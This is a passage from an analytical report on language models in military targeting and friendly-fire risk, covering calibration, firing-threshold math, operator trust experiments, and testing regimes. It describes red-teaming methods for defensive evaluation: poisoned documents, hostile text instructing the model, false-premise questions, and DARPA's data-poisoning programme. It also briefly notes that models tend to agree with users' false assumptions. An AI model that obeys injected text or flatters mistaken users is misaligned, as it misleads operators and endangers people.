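A model given a confidence threshold in its prompt may not apply it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of four small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated level. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions declined from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the level from 50 to 90 percent changed the share by less than one percentage point. A tester who saw 91 percent declined might well think the model was being careful, when it was mostly responding to the format. Larger models do respond to the stated level, though loosely. Kumaran and colleagues' fit implies that GPT-4o, when 80 percent confident, would decline half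 the time even at a threshold of 46 percent.

It is safer to have ordinary software, rather than the model, compare a recalibrated confidence figure with the threshold, because the software will at least apply the same rule every time. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate checker to estimate whether each answer from the model Qwen3-14B was right, and released only answers above a threshold. On trivia questions like those used in training, the system answered 31 percent of questions, compared with 20 percent for a simpler filter, and its error rate was 14.5 percent rather than 23 percent. On a second set of questions, with the same calibration, it scored worse than if it had answered nothing. Moon's external threshold also worked on familiar questions but did poorly on a different set. In both cases the change was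 fairly mild, from one collection of factual questions to another.

### How sure is sure enough to fire

Suppose the confidence figure is sound, and p is the true chance that a track is hostile. Let F be the cost of hitting a friend and M the cost of letting a missile through. Firing costs (1 − p) × F on average, and holding fire costs p × M. Firing is the better choice when the second is larger:

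**p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F ÷ (F + M)**

If failing to fire on an enemy is as bad as hitting a friend, the threshold for firing is a 50 percent chance that the track is hostile. If hitting a friend is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent. But a missile that reaches a warship can kill hundreds of people, while a fighter carries one or two. If failing to fire on an enemy is 100 times as bad as hitting a friend, the threshold is about 1 percent, and a captain who follows the formula will fire on tracks that are almost certainly friendly. This logic explains why a carrier crew in wartime treats an approaching aircraft as hostile until shown otherwise. A safeguard that always holds fire when in doubt can also lead to deaths.

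The formula assumes that this shot is the only defence. If decoys and close-range guns would stop 95 of every 100 missiles anyway, the shot can prevent at most 5 percent of M, and the threshold rises from 1 percent to about 17 percent. Spending on a second layer of defence therefore also gives friendly forces some protection.

Often the crew can also wait and check again. Let w be the harm from the delay, and assume for simplicity that the second check settles the identity. Waiting is better than both alternatives when p is between w ÷ M and 1 − w ÷ F. With F and M both at 100 and w at 10, the crew should wait whenever p is between 10 and 90 percent. As the track gets closer, w rises and this range narrows, until it disappears when w reaches 50. Flagging the model's uncertainty is valuable when p is within the range, but once the range disappears, the crew can do nothing about that uncertainty.

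The base-rate example shows how much depends on p being right. With a threshold of 90 percent, a crew that believes the displayed 98 percent will fire on all 39 tracks labeled hostile and hit about 20 friends. If engineers correct the display to 49 percent, the crew will hold fire on all of them and let 19 missiles through. A 90 percent threshold implies that hitting a friend is much worse than letting a missile through, so the second outcome is much better by that standard, but it is still not a success. To avoid both outcomes, the system must distinguish friends from missiles more reliably, which requires a better model or another source of evidence about those 39 tracks.

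Testing the model cannot determine F and M. Commanders have to choose them, and if they don't, whoever sets the software's default threshold will make that choice instead.

### What people do with flags

Suppose the software flags 100 of 1,000 tracks, and only two of the flagged tracks are mislabeled. A crew that checks every flag will find no error in 98 of them. It will probably soon check less carefully, much as identification faults seem to have become routine on Gettysburg. Research on stated confidence is consistent with this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that a system's stated confidence affected what people believed about its answers, but that the accuracy people had seen had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers.

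The same review also describes an experiment in which showing the AI's confidence did not improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. An operator who sees "52 percent hostile" and has only the same speed, height and missing IFF reply as the model is no better placed to judge. Hedged wording did not make decisions more accurate either, because it made people less likely to trust and accept answers, whether right or wrong.

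In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how displaying a model's uncertainty affects the way people check its answers. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from a small OpenAI model, half of them wrong, and let them search the web or follow links. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw an uncertainty figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each doubtful word.

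- The single figure made people less confident in their own answers.
- The step-by-step figures did the same, and also led people to check outside sources less.
- Word shading made people agree with the model more often.

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The step-by-step result is the most worrying for targeting, because people seem to have relied on a detailed account of the model's doubts instead of making the outside check it should have prompted. But answering medical questions without time pressure is very different from making targeting decisions on a warship, and the questions may have been too hard for any display to help.

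Experiments with older decision aids, closer to military work, have had mixed results. Some found that likelihood information helped people rely on the aid at the right times, and others found no overall benefit. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes a way to study this on military software. The method shows uncertainty about target identity on a digital map, as a label or as a dot with details on demand, and pauses a simulated battle at decision points to assess the user. A trial of that kind with friendly vehicles among the targets would be a good test to require before fielding.

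Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) proposes a specific display for targeting, such as "92% confident with ±15% calibration error". The intention is good, but the format implies that the true figure could be as high as 107 percent, and it treats error as equally likely in both directions when models are mostly overconfident. An operator would get more from a plain record, such as "of the last 100 tracks labelled like this, 77 were hostile". *Algorithmic Fratricide* also recommends showing when each sensor last updated and which sources contributed. This is probably the better half of the proposal, because it gives the operator something to check.

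Designers can also cut the number of flags. A doubtful track 200 miles away and heading out to sea doesn't need one. If the software flagged only tracks that the crew might fire on, and only while a further check could change the decision, the base-rate example would produce at most 39 flags instead of 100, and about half would be on friendly tracks.

### Faults the model has not been told about

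All these methods calculate confidence from the data the model receives. If a sensor fails and nobody reports it, the data and the calculated confidence both look normal.

A simple system might rely on IFF alone. Enemies never send a valid reply, and 2 percent of friends fail to reply because of a fault or an old code. Among the usual 1,000 tracks, 20 enemies and about 20 friends are silent, so a well-calibrated system gives each silent track about a 50 percent chance of being hostile. If the ship's IFF receiver then fails without an alarm, all 1,000 tracks are silent, and the system reports 50 percent for every one of them when the true figure is 2 percent. Asking the system again will produce the same answer, and recalibrating it on last month's data won't help because the receiver was working then.

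A model can learn to flag an ambiguous track or a field marked "no data". But when a sensor fault goes unreported, the input is identical to one that would justify the model's answer, so no method could detect the fault from that track alone. No published experiment appears to have measured how such a fault affects a language model's confidence in a track.

Normally about 4 percent of tracks are silent, so three in a row should be silent by chance about once in 16,000 times. A few lines of ordinary software could detect such runs and warn that the receiver may have failed, but three missiles arriving together would look the same. Regular test queries to the ship's own helicopter could distinguish a raid from a failed receiver.

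## Adversarial testing before fielding

In adversarial testing, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. For example, a tester with a simulator can switch off the IFF receiver, a failure that a crew at sea may not notice, and watch what the model, the other software and the crew do. The Tornado and Gettysburg shootdowns happened when several things were broken at once, so a test for fratricide has to combine failures in the same way.

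### What a fratricide test would contain

The Small Wars Journal article *Algorithmic Fratricide* proposes testing targeting software under conditions that include vehicles from NATO and non-NATO allies, captured or repurposed equipment, rare cases with severe consequences, degraded and spoofed sensors, and lost communications that leave the system with stale data. The testers would be data scientists, operational planners, electronic-warfare specialists, and liaison officers from allied forces, who know which vehicles their own troops use. The article is mostly about software that combines sensor data, but nearly all of these tests also apply to a language model that reads the same data.

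One of its invented examples is a T-72, a Soviet-designed tank, with an allied crew. The training data contained T-72s only on the enemy side, so the system labels this one hostile with 89 percent confidence. The fault may simply be that the list of labels has no entry for a friendly T-72. If so, better sensors won't help, but a tester could find the problem by reading the list. In another example, the system flags a convoy of allied troops in unmarked vehicles as hostile, and an intelligence cell working over a delayed voice link identifies the troops as allied just before the strike. A tester could rerun that scenario with the message arriving a minute later.

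A language model needs some further tests because it also reads documents and answers questions. O'Brien (2025), a former chief evaluator at the US Army Evaluation Center, describes many of them in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*. O'Brien suggests planting obsolete, contradictory and poisoned documents among the genuine ones, and asking questions that none of the documents can answer, so that "I don't know" is the correct reply. Testers should also include questions with a false assumption, because training tends to make models agree with the user. For example, observers on Gettysburg wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. In a test, an officer on a carrier might type the same claim and ask about an approaching track while the landing list shows two jets still in the air.

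Put together, a fratricide test might include these cases:

| Condition | Example | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Allied or captured equipment | Allied troops drive a T-72 | Friendly or unknown |
| Stale position | A platoon near the aim point last reported ten minutes ago | A warning about the age of the report |
| Missing position | A friendly vehicle's radio is broken | Friendly or unknown |
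| Failed IFF | The receiver stops working without an alarm | An alarm from other software, and no hostile label based on silence |
| Spoofed sensor | Radar and data link disagree about where a jet is | A report of the conflict |
| Hostile text | An intercepted message contains an instruction to the model | No change to the label |
| Mistaken user | An officer wrongly says that all aircraft have landed | A correction |
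| Real enemy | A missile arrives under any of these conditions | Hostile |

Without the last row, a program that labels everything friendly would get a perfect score.

Comparing cases that differ in one fact helps testers locate a fault. If the model labels a returning jet friendly with today's IFF code and hostile with yesterday's, the code explains the difference. But faults can also combine, and ten conditions that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations. Testers often cover only every pair of conditions, which takes as few as six well-chosen runs. Those runs might not include a case like Gettysburg, where the data link, IFF and two radars all had problems around a change of shift, so testers should also recreate known accidents in full.

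Testers also need to run each case many times. If a model labels a jet hostile in one run out of ten, about 30 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing the error. Differences in wording are harmless if all 30 summaries of a track mention that IFF is down, but not if three of them leave it out. O'Brien also describes a test for wavering, in which the tester replies to a correct answer with "Are you sure?" and checks whether the model changes it.

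In a simulation the true identity of every track is known, so ordinary software can score the labels. Summaries are harder to score. Developers often use a second language model for this, but it makes mistakes too, and O'Brien prefers a panel of human experts for anything that calls for judgement.

Testing the model alone would miss many causes of friendly fire. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages a Pentagon research programme on attacking military AI, complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that such work has been "overly focused on the model". An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. Tests should also include crews working with a realistic workload and deadline, some of them without the model for comparison.

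### The rule of three

Suppose a system gets through the whole test without labelling a single friend hostile. How low does that show its error rate to be?

Let p be the true chance of a hostile label on a friendly track, and n the number of independent trials. The chance of no errors at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a clean result would be very unlikely, so statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

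**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

**p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 1 percent after 300 error-free trials and about 0.1 percent after 3,000. Testers need about 30,000 error-free trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 trials if one error occurs. Only friendly tracks count towards these totals, because the error rate is the share of friends that the system labels hostile.

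Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 is not especially safe. A force that assesses 10,000 friendly objects in a campaign could still expect to label up to one of them hostile, and later checks would have to catch the mistake.

One machine could run 30,000 software-only trials in two days if each answer took 5.7 seconds, as it did for the stronger model in the drone simulation by Ullah and colleagues. A crew that needed a minute for each track would take 500 hours, or about 12 working weeks. Running that many trials with real aircraft is not feasible, since the whole coalition flew only about 41,000 sorties in a month of war in 2003.

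Testers can save crew time by testing the model and the crews separately. They first measure how often the model mislabels friends, using software alone, then give crews a few hundred wrong labels and count how many they miss. If the model's rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and crews miss 5 percent of the wrong labels, the combined rate is at most about 1 in 200,000. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so they should come from the model's own mistakes where possible. The test will also tend to understate how many errors crews miss in the field, because crews that see an error every few minutes will be more alert than crews that see one a year.

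### Enemies, similar scenarios and updates

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a representative sample of the conditions the system will meet in use. An enemy has good reason to make those conditions different. Suppose the model fails badly under a condition that occurs by chance on 1 track in 100,000. A random test of 30,000 tracks has a 74 percent chance of never including it. An enemy who discovers the condition can then create it around every friendly aircraft in the area, and the error rate measured in the test will no longer predict the rate in use.

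Similar trials weaken the bound even without an enemy. A test team with a limited budget might write 300 scenarios and make 100 variations of each by changing the wind or a jet's speed. That makes 30,000 trials on paper. If all the variations of a scenario pass or fail together, there are really only 300, and the bound is 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent. Usually the overlap is partial, and a standard approximation gives the equivalent number of independent trials:

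**n ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)**

Here k is the number of variations per scenario and ρ is the correlation between the results of two variations. With k at 100 and ρ at only 0.1, the 30,000 trials provide as much evidence as about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.11 percent, 11 times weaker than if all the trials were independent. Running 1,000 tracks 30 times each causes the same problem. The repeats show how much the model's answers vary but add little evidence about tracks outside the thousand.

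O'Brien points to two related mistakes. The first is leaving earlier questions in the model's context, where they can influence later answers, so the trials are not independent. The second is pooling trials that are not about equally hard. If 29,000 of the 30,000 tracks are routine landings and 1,000 have failed IFF, a test with no errors puts the bound on the error rate for failed IFF at 0.3 percent. A carrier's captain needs that bound, which can't be seen in the overall figure.

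The bound also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. O'Brien notes that small changes can noticeably affect performance and recommends repeating the tests after each update. Updates may come often. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that a Pentagon strategy released in January 2026 requires adopting frontier models within 30 days of their release. They argue that "test now, deploy forever" suited older AI, which did one task and stayed fixed, but doesn't suit models that change constantly.

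A two-day automated run fits into 30 days, but twelve weeks of crew trials do not. A team that had already built its simulator and scenarios could run the old and new versions on the same tracks and have people examine only the cases where the answers differ. That would catch many new faults, but not those the two versions share. Some scenarios also have to stay secret, because developers who have seen them can tune the next model to pass.

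### Finding faults without certifying a rate

*Hallucinating the Firing Solution* claims that no current method can test a language model well enough for use in weapons. Its main reason is that the same input can produce different outputs, so a system that passed its tests may fail in the next engagement, and nobody can build a reproducible case for its safety. The essay still calls for testing with manipulated inputs, repeated identical inputs, and scenarios unlike the training data.

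The essay's argument is weaker where it relies on random output, because the rule of three applies to random errors in a language model as well as it does to a batch of light bulbs. Enemies, unfamiliar conditions and updates are more serious problems, and the essay is largely right about them. No realistic number of trials can certify that a language model will mislabel fewer than 1 in 10,000 friendly aircraft in a war against an opponent who is trying to cause such errors.

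*AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, points out that a small change of input can also make conventional programs behave wildly, and that no general method can prove in advance how every program will behave. The comparison slightly understates the problem with language models, because engineers can prove useful things about particular small programs, such as the few lines of code that block a hostile label when IFF codes are missing, but nobody can do that for the judgement of a large model.

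Testing can still lower the risk, because it finds specific faults that engineers can remove. A fault that affects 1 friendly track in 500 will almost certainly appear in 3,000 random trials, while one that affects 1 in 100,000 has a 3 percent chance of appearing. Random tests therefore tend to expose the most common faults first, and a deliberate search can find some of the rare ones. In the drone simulation, showing the models intruders disguised as birds exposed a serious weakness, and a one-sentence warning then removed it for the stronger model. The warning lowered the error rate for that disguise, although the remaining error rate was still unknown.

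Failures are also much easier to interpret than passes. It takes 30,000 clean trials to support a claim of 1 error in 10,000, but three errors in the first 300 are enough to reject it. If the claim were true, the chance of seeing that many would be about 1 in 200,000, so a navy could rule out a bad system within an afternoon.

The essay's account of the carrier Enterprise supports testing before fielding. In 1961 the Navy installed a new phased-array radar on the ship without adequate trials on land, and later replaced it. The author argues that such trials would have revealed the problems before installation. But a test result does not protect anyone by itself, as the Patriot's well-known Mode IV weakness showed.

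The usual objection to more testing is that it delays fielding. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, adversarial tests take weeks, whereas a friendly-fire incident could halt a system's use for months. That is plausible, but the article gives no measured times for either, and by the article's own account, data sets covering many allies' equipment are slow and expensive to build.

### Military red-teaming so far

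A red team plays the attacker to find a system's weaknesses. The largest published Pentagon red-team exercise with language models tested them on medical tasks, not targeting. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran it for the Pentagon's AI office. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions (Fox, *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*). They found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases" (Defense One, *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*, 2025).

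The eight hundred findings show that a crowd of ordinary users can find many problems in a short exercise, but the count is not an error rate because it depends on how many people looked and for how long. For targeting, the equivalent crowd would be air-defence operators and pilots, and the Pentagon has not published an exercise with them.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is working on attacks against battlefield AI. Its SABER programme, announced in March 2025, aims to build a red team to serve as a model over 24 months. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that researchers had mostly demonstrated such attacks in laboratories, with control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. It was unclear how well the attacks would work in a real operation. As a result, the risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown", according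 to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*.

After four months of preparation, SABER teams spend nine months attacking self-driving ground vehicles in four exercises, using the results of each to improve their methods. They then repeat the work with drones and write up the techniques. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract for the programme. No results are public yet. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming language models but neglecting older kinds of machine learning, which SABER concentrates on. Its findings should therefore be more useful for the sensors that feed a language model than for the model itself.

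The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, calls for testing how people and AI work together and whether users trust the system to the right degree. Another Department of Defense guidebook (2025), on autonomous systems, lists adversarial testing among its methods.

The most demanding document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, the realistic trials with ordinary troops late in development. It requires test data that developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. Testers must evaluate the model inside the complete system, include attacks on the AI, and consider how compressing the model to fit different hardware affects it. They must also assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

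Much of that would make a good fratricide test. But the manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, although it requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, a problem best known in generative AI. It is due to be updated when test procedures mature. Work on those procedures was still going on in September 2025, when Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, presented a way to trace hazards in language models that answer from retrieved documents. They work at MITRE, a nonprofit that was helping the Pentagon develop test strategies for generative AI.

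### The Pentagon's test office

DOT&E, the office that checks whether operational tests are realistic enough, lost most of its staff in 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cut in May, citing redundant work and projected savings of $300 million a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

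| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

Reports of the staff cut range from about half to three-quarters, partly because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled. Early reports compared 94 employees with a planned staff of 30 civilians and 15 service members.

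The office closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies and oversees few of the programmes that use the Pentagon's fast route for new equipment, both of which bear directly on language models. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's oversight list included 15 of about 110 such programmes in February 2026. Staff told the GAO that they now had more programmes each, some in fields they did not know well, and that there were gaps in electronic warfare expertise. These staff would judge whether a test of jammed or spoofed sensors was realistic.

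Scrutiny fell by less than the shorter list suggests, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of this. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the armed services still run their own tests. But a second opinion is most useful when the first comes from an organisation that wants the system soon, and all the services are under orders to move faster.

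DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows no collapse in testing so far. The office found testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, much as in the previous nine years. It judged 4 of 11 systems operationally effective, compared with 53 percent over those years, but 11 systems are too few to show a decline. The reasons for inadequate testing are more worrying for AI, and include fielding systems early without an operational test and testing versions that differed from the fielded ones. The office also rejected two planning documents that year because the programmes lacked the resources to check their simulations against reality. A 30,000-trial fratricide test would depend entirely on such a simulation.

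Demand for testing is growing. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier AI on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry argue that it did not expand its capacity to evaluate them enough to keep up. A board created under the January strategy can waive testing requirements that are not written into law. DOT&E wrote in March that measuring the risks of AI-enabled systems requires expertise in software integration and data analytics, and that it planned to study which skills the Pentagon had lost in the recent cuts.

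## Giving a person real authority over the decision

Some faults will get past any affordable test. A person's approval of every strike, which armed forces usually cite in reply, can mean very little if that person lacks real authority, which is the ability to check a recommendation against the evidence in the time available and to refuse it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 formally decided to fire but lacked this authority.

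Official rules mostly cover formal authority. In the Israeli military, only a commander can make the final decision to use force, and AI tools do not change that, according to an article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE*. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that sets no minimum for time or evidence. Published Australian doctrine has no standard for a commander who approves an AI's recommendation in under 90 seconds, according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that a "human-in-the-loop" gives a false sense of security, because putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk.

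### What real authority requires

A reviewer needs access to the evidence behind a recommendation, such as the image, the radar track or the radio log, with the time of each. A summary written by the language model is not enough, because the reviewer would then be checking the model's recommendation against the model's own account of the evidence.

The reviewer also needs time to use the evidence and must know how the system fails. For example, a reviewer who knows that the software treats a missing IFF reply as suspicious will consider whether a friendly unit's transponder is dead. Knowing only that the system is "95 percent accurate" would not help the reviewer identify that possibility.

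The last condition is that the person must be free to refuse, which requires more than a rule permitting it. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will approve by default. Talbert adds that career risk and the way commanders judge performance shape behaviour as strongly as the software does.

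Having more of one condition rarely makes up for lacking another. At Minab, for example, extra time would not have helped a reviewer who had only the outdated record.

### How long a review takes

Strike planning has room for real authority, even at the pace of the Iran war, which Opinio Juris puts at roughly 1,000 targets a day. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each target, enough to open a recent image and compare the aim point with friendly positions:

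1,000 × 10 minutes = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours

That is seven reviewers on duty around the clock, or about 21 people in eight-hour shifts. This is a small number for a large air campaign, but militaries buy the software to reduce staff. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps needed 20 people with Maven to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Adding 21 reviewers would roughly double that staff of 20.

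Demand for new targets also tends to rise during a war. A former senior military official told Defense One, in *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, that after about two weeks the prepared target list runs low and commanders start asking how fast staff can generate more. If the number of targets doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, a reviewer who had ten minutes for each target now has five.

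In ground support, a request may have to be answered within five minutes. A reviewer can't examine everything in that time, but can make one or two checks that the designers chose in advance, such as reading the coordinates back to the caller and confirming that they are not the caller's own position. Refusing is also harder here, because it may leave troops under fire without help.

An air defence crew may have only seconds to act, so its commander has to decide before the attack what evidence is needed to label a target hostile, when the crew must hold fire and who may stop a shot. Once the engagement begins, the crew can do little more than veto a shot.

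In some fast tasks a person should not intervene. Kahn notes that when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the correct angle more reliably. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft. But catapult launches are much alike, while the aircraft around a carrier under attack may behave in ways that nobody has tested.

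### Do people follow the machine or ignore it?

An operator can cause friendly fire by trusting a machine's output either more or less than its reliability warrants. Too much trust, called automation bias, may lead the operator to accept a false hostile label. Too little, called algorithm aversion, may lead the operator to dismiss a correct friendly one.

The largest experiment on the question, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), used a task close to friendly fire. It asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person had ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft from a partly hidden image. In most rounds the person then saw advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers made the advice right or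 wrong at random and described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. How often they did so after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgement among the experienced.

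The curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants also got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. Some direct evidence that experience helped comes from the people who had done badly in practice. Their accuracy in using AI advice rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

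Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could verify the answer from the image:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
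| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted for background | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two middle rows describe the same mistake. The lower percentages are shares of all rounds, including those with correct advice. The higher ones are more useful because they measure how often a person accepts a wrong recommendation. If the difference carried over to combat, reviewers like the cadets would let through fewer than half as many of the system's errors.

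Kahn and colleagues present the last row as algorithm aversion, but the figure probably overstates that aversion. They write that they counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer. Yet their count of 1,592 public rounds almost exactly matches the number expected if they had included all the easy rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 percent). Many people counted as rejecting correct advice had therefore probably already given the same answer. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

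Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as fully trained (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference to young members of the public.

West Point's teaching, which includes AI, may not explain the difference between the cadets and the public, because nobody assigned people to it at random. The cadets were also better at the task, and they answered three years after the public, when far more people had used chatbots. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but such adjustments can't account for every other difference between the groups. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

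*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, found that Israeli military personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from targeting software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that the study found no evidence of automation bias, but calls it a single study "with clear limitations".

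An important limitation for friendly fire is that the experiment compared trust in software with trust in people, and someone can trust both too much. For example, reviewers who approve 80 percent of bad targets from an analyst and 70 percent of the same targets from an AI (invented figures) show aversion to the AI but are still poor reviewers.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 81 Australian trainee officers watched short video clips of a person approaching friendly troops with a weapon, a camera or a phone. Each participant controlled a simulated remote weapon and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those produced by image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The first 54 participants saw clear footage and made the correct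 decision 77.6 percent of the time. The other 27 saw blurred footage and were correct 69.4 percent of the time. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either group.

The blurred test was too small to rule out an important effect. With 27 people, 12 clips each and three labelling conditions, it produced only about 108 decisions per condition, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Participants themselves reported that, in blurred footage, wrong labels had harmed their decisions in 45 percent of cases.

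An oddly shaped camera misled participants far more than any label did. In clear footage, the modeled chance of a correct decision was 94 percent when a uniformed person carried a rifle and 32 percent when that person carried the camera. The F-15 pilots made a similar error in 1994 when they mistook Black Hawks with unfamiliar fuel tanks for Hinds. A correct label should be most useful in such cases, but the participants gave it little weight.

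### Why the results differ

People tend to trust a machine that they have not yet seen make a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Many of the Australian participants stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the researchers had also warned participants that labels could be wrong. An experiment with frequent errors will therefore tend to produce aversion, while an operator who works for weeks without noticing an error may become much more trusting than anyone in these studies.

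Horowitz and Kahn's participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which probably made them more reluctant to change it. An analyst using Maven usually sees the machine's suggestion first. The Australians could also watch the person on the screen, while an air defence operator sees a symbol the system has produced and may have no independent view of the aircraft.

High stakes seem to have the opposite effect, as they did among the Israelis. But the stakes in a survey are hypothetical. Nobody will die if a participant chooses wrongly, no superior is demanding more targets, and the participant has not been awake for 20 hours. The Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds each, and several participants complained that they felt no urgency. The aircraft surveys did impose time limits, but they could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses a danger because the machine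 raised no alarm.

None of the four experiments tested a conversation with a language model. A model's fluent reasons may persuade people more than a label does. Defense One reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models sometimes relied on answers they knew were wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper cited in the same article found that a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Both findings come from civilian use, but they are a reason to doubt that the aversion to simple labels will carry over to language models.

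### When the crew overrides correct data

A person with authority over the decision can add errors as well as remove them, as happened when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The victims were civilians, not friendly forces, but the crew made the same kind of identification error that occurs in fratricide.

The airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian IFF code. The ship's radar showed the climb, but the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them, and the captain fired two missiles. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that investigators suggested stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part. The ship was fighting Iranian speedboats at the time, and the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide, according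 to the newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

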